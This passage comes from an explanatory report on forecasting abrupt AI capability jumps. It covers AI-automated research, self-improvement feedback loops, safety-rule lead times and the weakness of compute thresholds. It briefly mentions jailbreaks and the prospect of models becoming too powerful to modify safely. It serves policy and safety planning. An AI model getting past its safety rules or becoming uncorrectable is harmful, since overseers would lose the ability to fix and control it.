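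These are very small samples, and Brundage was predicting milestones, not jumps. A forecaster could still use such signs to raise the assumed rate of jumps in one field, for example from one every ten years to one every five.

### AI systems that do research

If AI doubled the speed of all research, jumps that now come every ten years on average would come every five. The chance of at least one in five years would rise from 39% to 63%. But the trend would also be twice as fast, so a gain once worth three years of progress would be worth 1.5, and the expected shift would stay at 1.5 years. Progress would become jumpier relative to its trend only if AI sped up the search for rare, important ideas more than it sped up refinement.

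The evidence from 2026 points more towards refinement. If AI's help with research explains part of the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons, as Davidson thinks, that help has made the trend steeper without causing a clear jump. Models also did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, a task with no answer key. But the Atari learning rule Disco57 shows that automated search can produce new algorithms when their success can be scored.

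AI research could also feed on itself. Suppose each improvement helps AI systems find further improvements worth $r$ times as much, which lead to more in turn. The total effect is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total gain is twice the original gain when $r = 0.5$, 5 times when $r = 0.8$ and 20 times when $r = 0.95$, and it has no limit when $r$ is 1 or above. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so people would have time to notice the smaller multiples. Yudkowsky thinks the interval between the two could be a month or even an hour. Their disagreement is about how quickly $r$ will rise, so both could accept the formula. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate everything else.

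*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human review, describes the automation of AI research as the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. It recommends that laboratories measure this automation in a standard way, and that governments reconsider their plans if, for example, AI completes software projects that take several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. At the current rate, METR's longest time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in less than six months, though still with only a 50% success rate.

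### Testing and compute thresholds

Suppose a dangerous ability is five years away on the current trend and new safety rules take three years to prepare, which leaves a margin of two years. If jumps worth three years of progress happen once a decade on average, the ability has a 26% chance of arriving before the rules.

Abrupt gains also make it harder to learn from mistakes. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. Developers now fix many jailbreaks after release. If capabilities rose very fast, developers might have to fix them all beforehand, because the model could become too powerful to modify safely.

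Many safety rules use training compute to identify which models need attention. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Better algorithms weaken any such threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after a little over two years a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute can match one trained at the threshold today. Regulators can keep up with that by regularly lowering the threshold. A jump with a compute-equivalent gain of ten, Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training, has the same effect at once.

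The same problem affects a developer who tests for dangerous abilities each time training compute grows fourfold. A tenfold algorithmic gain exceeds that fourfold interval, but it would not trigger a test because it does not increase the compute used. Developers could also test after every major change in training method, and whenever a benchmark score falls outside the range they forecast. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities, and warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if AGI came in the late 2020s.

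Compute thresholds remain useful as a first filter because regulators can apply them before there is a finished model to test. They also work better for ideas that bring their largest gains at high compute, such as the Transformer, because the most capable models that use them are likely to be above the threshold. They work less well for a method that gives small models a large gain, or one that developers can add to a trained model with little extra compute.
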